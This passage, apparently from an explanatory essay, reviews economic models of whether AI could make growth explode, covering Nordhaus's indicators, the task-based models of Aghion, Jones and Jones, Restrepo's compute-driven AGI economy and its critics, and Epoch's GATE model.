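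Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The other 47% includes depreciation and the income of the self-employed as well as capital income. If all of it is counted as capital's share, that share would reach 80% around 2096 at Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, which is very close to his original date. At twice that pace, it would get there around 2061. Labour's share has been falling since about 1980, so the record low is not by itself a sign of AI.

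Wages are a clearer indicator. Hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year after inflation, about half as fast as productivity. The extraordinary wage growth that eventually occurs in Nordhaus's simulation has not begun.

Spending on data centres in 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on the share of information capital. It moves that test further in the positive direction, but probably only slightly. Suppose companies put 2% of American output into data-centre computers each year, the computers lose a quarter of their value annually, and all private capital is worth two years of output. After two years, the new computers would make up a little under 2% of private capital. If spending continued at that rate, their share would level off at 4%, because new purchases would only offset the value that older computers lost. For information capital to dominate the economy, spending on it would have to keep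 growing much faster than output.

Spending on AI chips may change one of Nordhaus's secondary findings. He estimated that the elasticity of substitution between computers and other capital fell to 0.60 in 2000–15, because computers became cheaper and their share of the capital stock declined. If the relative price of a kind of capital halves while its share doubles, the implied elasticity is about 2. Companies are now spending far more on AI chips as the price of computing falls, so a new estimate would probably be above 1. But these purchases partly reflect what investors expect AI to do later.

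The remaining results probably still hold. The new spending raises capital relative to output, but by only a few percent of yearly output on the assumptions above, and it would take many years to establish that the rise is accelerating. There is also little sign that hidden gains are spreading to other industries. Productivity in manufacturing, which includes computer makers, rose at an annual rate of just 0.3% in the third quarter.

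### When automation makes growth explode

Capital's share of income may be a poor test of whether a singularity is approaching. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models production as a large number of complementary tasks, so the tasks done least well limit output. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year until they do almost everything, yet growth stays steady and capital's share settles at about a third. The automated tasks become so cheap that people spend little on them, while the few that still need labour stay expensive. In another simulation, growth accelerates for 150 years while capital's share doesn't change at all.

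Aghion and colleagues then give four examples of what would make growth explode. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, as in Nordhaus's simulation. In a "Type II" explosion, output follows something like a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date.

| What machines do | What else has to be true | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Every task in making goods | Technology keeps improving | Type I |
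| Every task in finding new ideas | Existing ideas make new ones easier to find | Type II |
| Enough tasks in both, with an elasticity of 1 | The condition below | Type II |
| Mental tasks, with an AI that improves itself | Each gain in intelligence speeds up the next, and the AI also finds ways to transform physical work | Type II |

The third example is the most interesting because people still do some of the work. Let machines do a fraction *a* of the tasks in production and *b* of the tasks in research, and let *φ* measure how much existing ideas help researchers to find new ones. If output rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, growth explodes when

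*b* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *φ*)

If machines do the same fraction of both kinds of work, that fraction must exceed 50% when *φ* is 0, and 67% when *φ* is −1, meaning that ideas get harder to find. With an elasticity of 1, the fraction of tasks that machines do equals capital's share of spending. Taking the latest figures at face value, *a* is 0.47, and *b* is about 0.3 because labour accounts for roughly 70% of research spending. Growth would then explode only if *φ* were above 0.43. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that innovation is becoming harder, which suggests a lower value. (Charles Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong. He credits the economist Philip Trammell with finding the mistake and supplying a correct proof, and links to another by ChatGPT.)

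A singularity is harder to reach when the elasticity is below 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and a superintelligence makes the tasks that account for 90% of costs infinitely productive. Output would rise tenfold, then stop rising until someone improved the remaining 10%. A tenfold rise would transform people's lives, but it would be a singularity in Nordhaus's sense only if it happened quickly, and even then the rapid growth would end.

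The tasks that hold output back might be ones that no amount of intelligence can improve much. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power stations, whose efficiency is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. They also note that computers had become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth had not accelerated. Jones makes the same point in *AI and Our Economic Future*, noting that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times as productive. He still considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, and expects the tasks that hold output back, or "weak links", to slow the acceleration rather than prevent it.

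The weak-link argument is a good reason not to expect output to keep pace with computing. It is less convincing as a forecast, because past computers could do only a narrow set of tasks. If AI and robots learned to do the tasks that now limit output, those tasks would no longer hold it back.

### An economy that grows as fast as its compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. Restrepo assumes that the world's supply of compute keeps growing. He calls some work, such as producing energy or food, a "bottleneck" because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. He calls the rest "supplementary", such as the arts, hospitality and possibly academic economics.

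Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

*Y* = *B*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the total amount of compute, *H* is the compute needed to reproduce everything that people do, and *B* is the output from each unit. Before AGI, compute and labour had to work together, but now they simply add up. A worker earns the value of the compute that she saves. *H* doesn't grow unless the population does, so as *Q* grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero and output comes to grow at the same rate as compute.

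This model gives total compute a more direct role than any other discussed here. With an estimated 44 GW of AI data-centre capacity and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the world's AI chips could do about 0.4% as much computing as all human brains. If the software for AGI became available tomorrow, compute would supply only about 0.4% of output, which would be barely noticeable in the growth figures. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, it would supply about 27%. The result also depends on whether AGI would need as much compute as a brain.

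Restrepo extends the model to scientific research. If machines also do all the bottleneck work in science, output grows at *g*(1 + 1/*β*), where *g* is the growth rate of compute and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* = 1, output grows twice as fast as compute. Growth is faster but still constant, so Restrepo concludes there would be no singularity unless the amount of compute exploded.

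The economy Restrepo describes would, however, have a singularity by Nordhaus's definition. Restrepo reports that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. Output growing at that rate would exceed Nordhaus's 20% threshold even without automated science. The economists disagree more about whether "singularity" should mean very fast growth or growth that keeps getting faster than about what might happen.

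In Restrepo's model, the path of wages also depends on what is delaying automation. If it is a shortage of compute, companies automate each kind of work gradually, and total wages rise smoothly. If companies are instead waiting for better algorithms, machines take over a task as soon as they can do it, and the pay of the people who did it can drop suddenly. Abrupt falls in pay for particular skills would therefore suggest that compute was already plentiful.

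The main criticism comes from *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025). They object that he takes growth in compute as given, although someone has to pay for it and engineers have to keep making it cheaper. They show that yearly improvement in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18. AI chips have improved faster, but much of the recent growth in AI computing came from buying more of them, and spending on chips can't outgrow the economy for ever. If doing a task with AI remains more expensive than paying a person, companies may stop adding compute long before they have automated everything.

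Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that doubling compute and labour would double output. Shortages of materials such as rare earths could prevent this unless AI found substitutes. Some work, such as professional sport, may be valuable only because a person does it. They concede that such work isn't a serious obstacle to growth, since the economy could expand without limit as long as machines did enough of the other tasks.

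Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) addresses the objection about paying for compute by including investment in the model. It links the compute used for AI to the tasks AI can automate, and links the resulting output to investment in the next round. It also includes extra costs for expanding quickly. The model therefore calculates growth in compute instead of assuming it, and a shortage of money or a poor return on automation can slow that growth. Users choose the parameters to compare scenarios, so a run that ends in explosive growth is only as credible as the values they enter.
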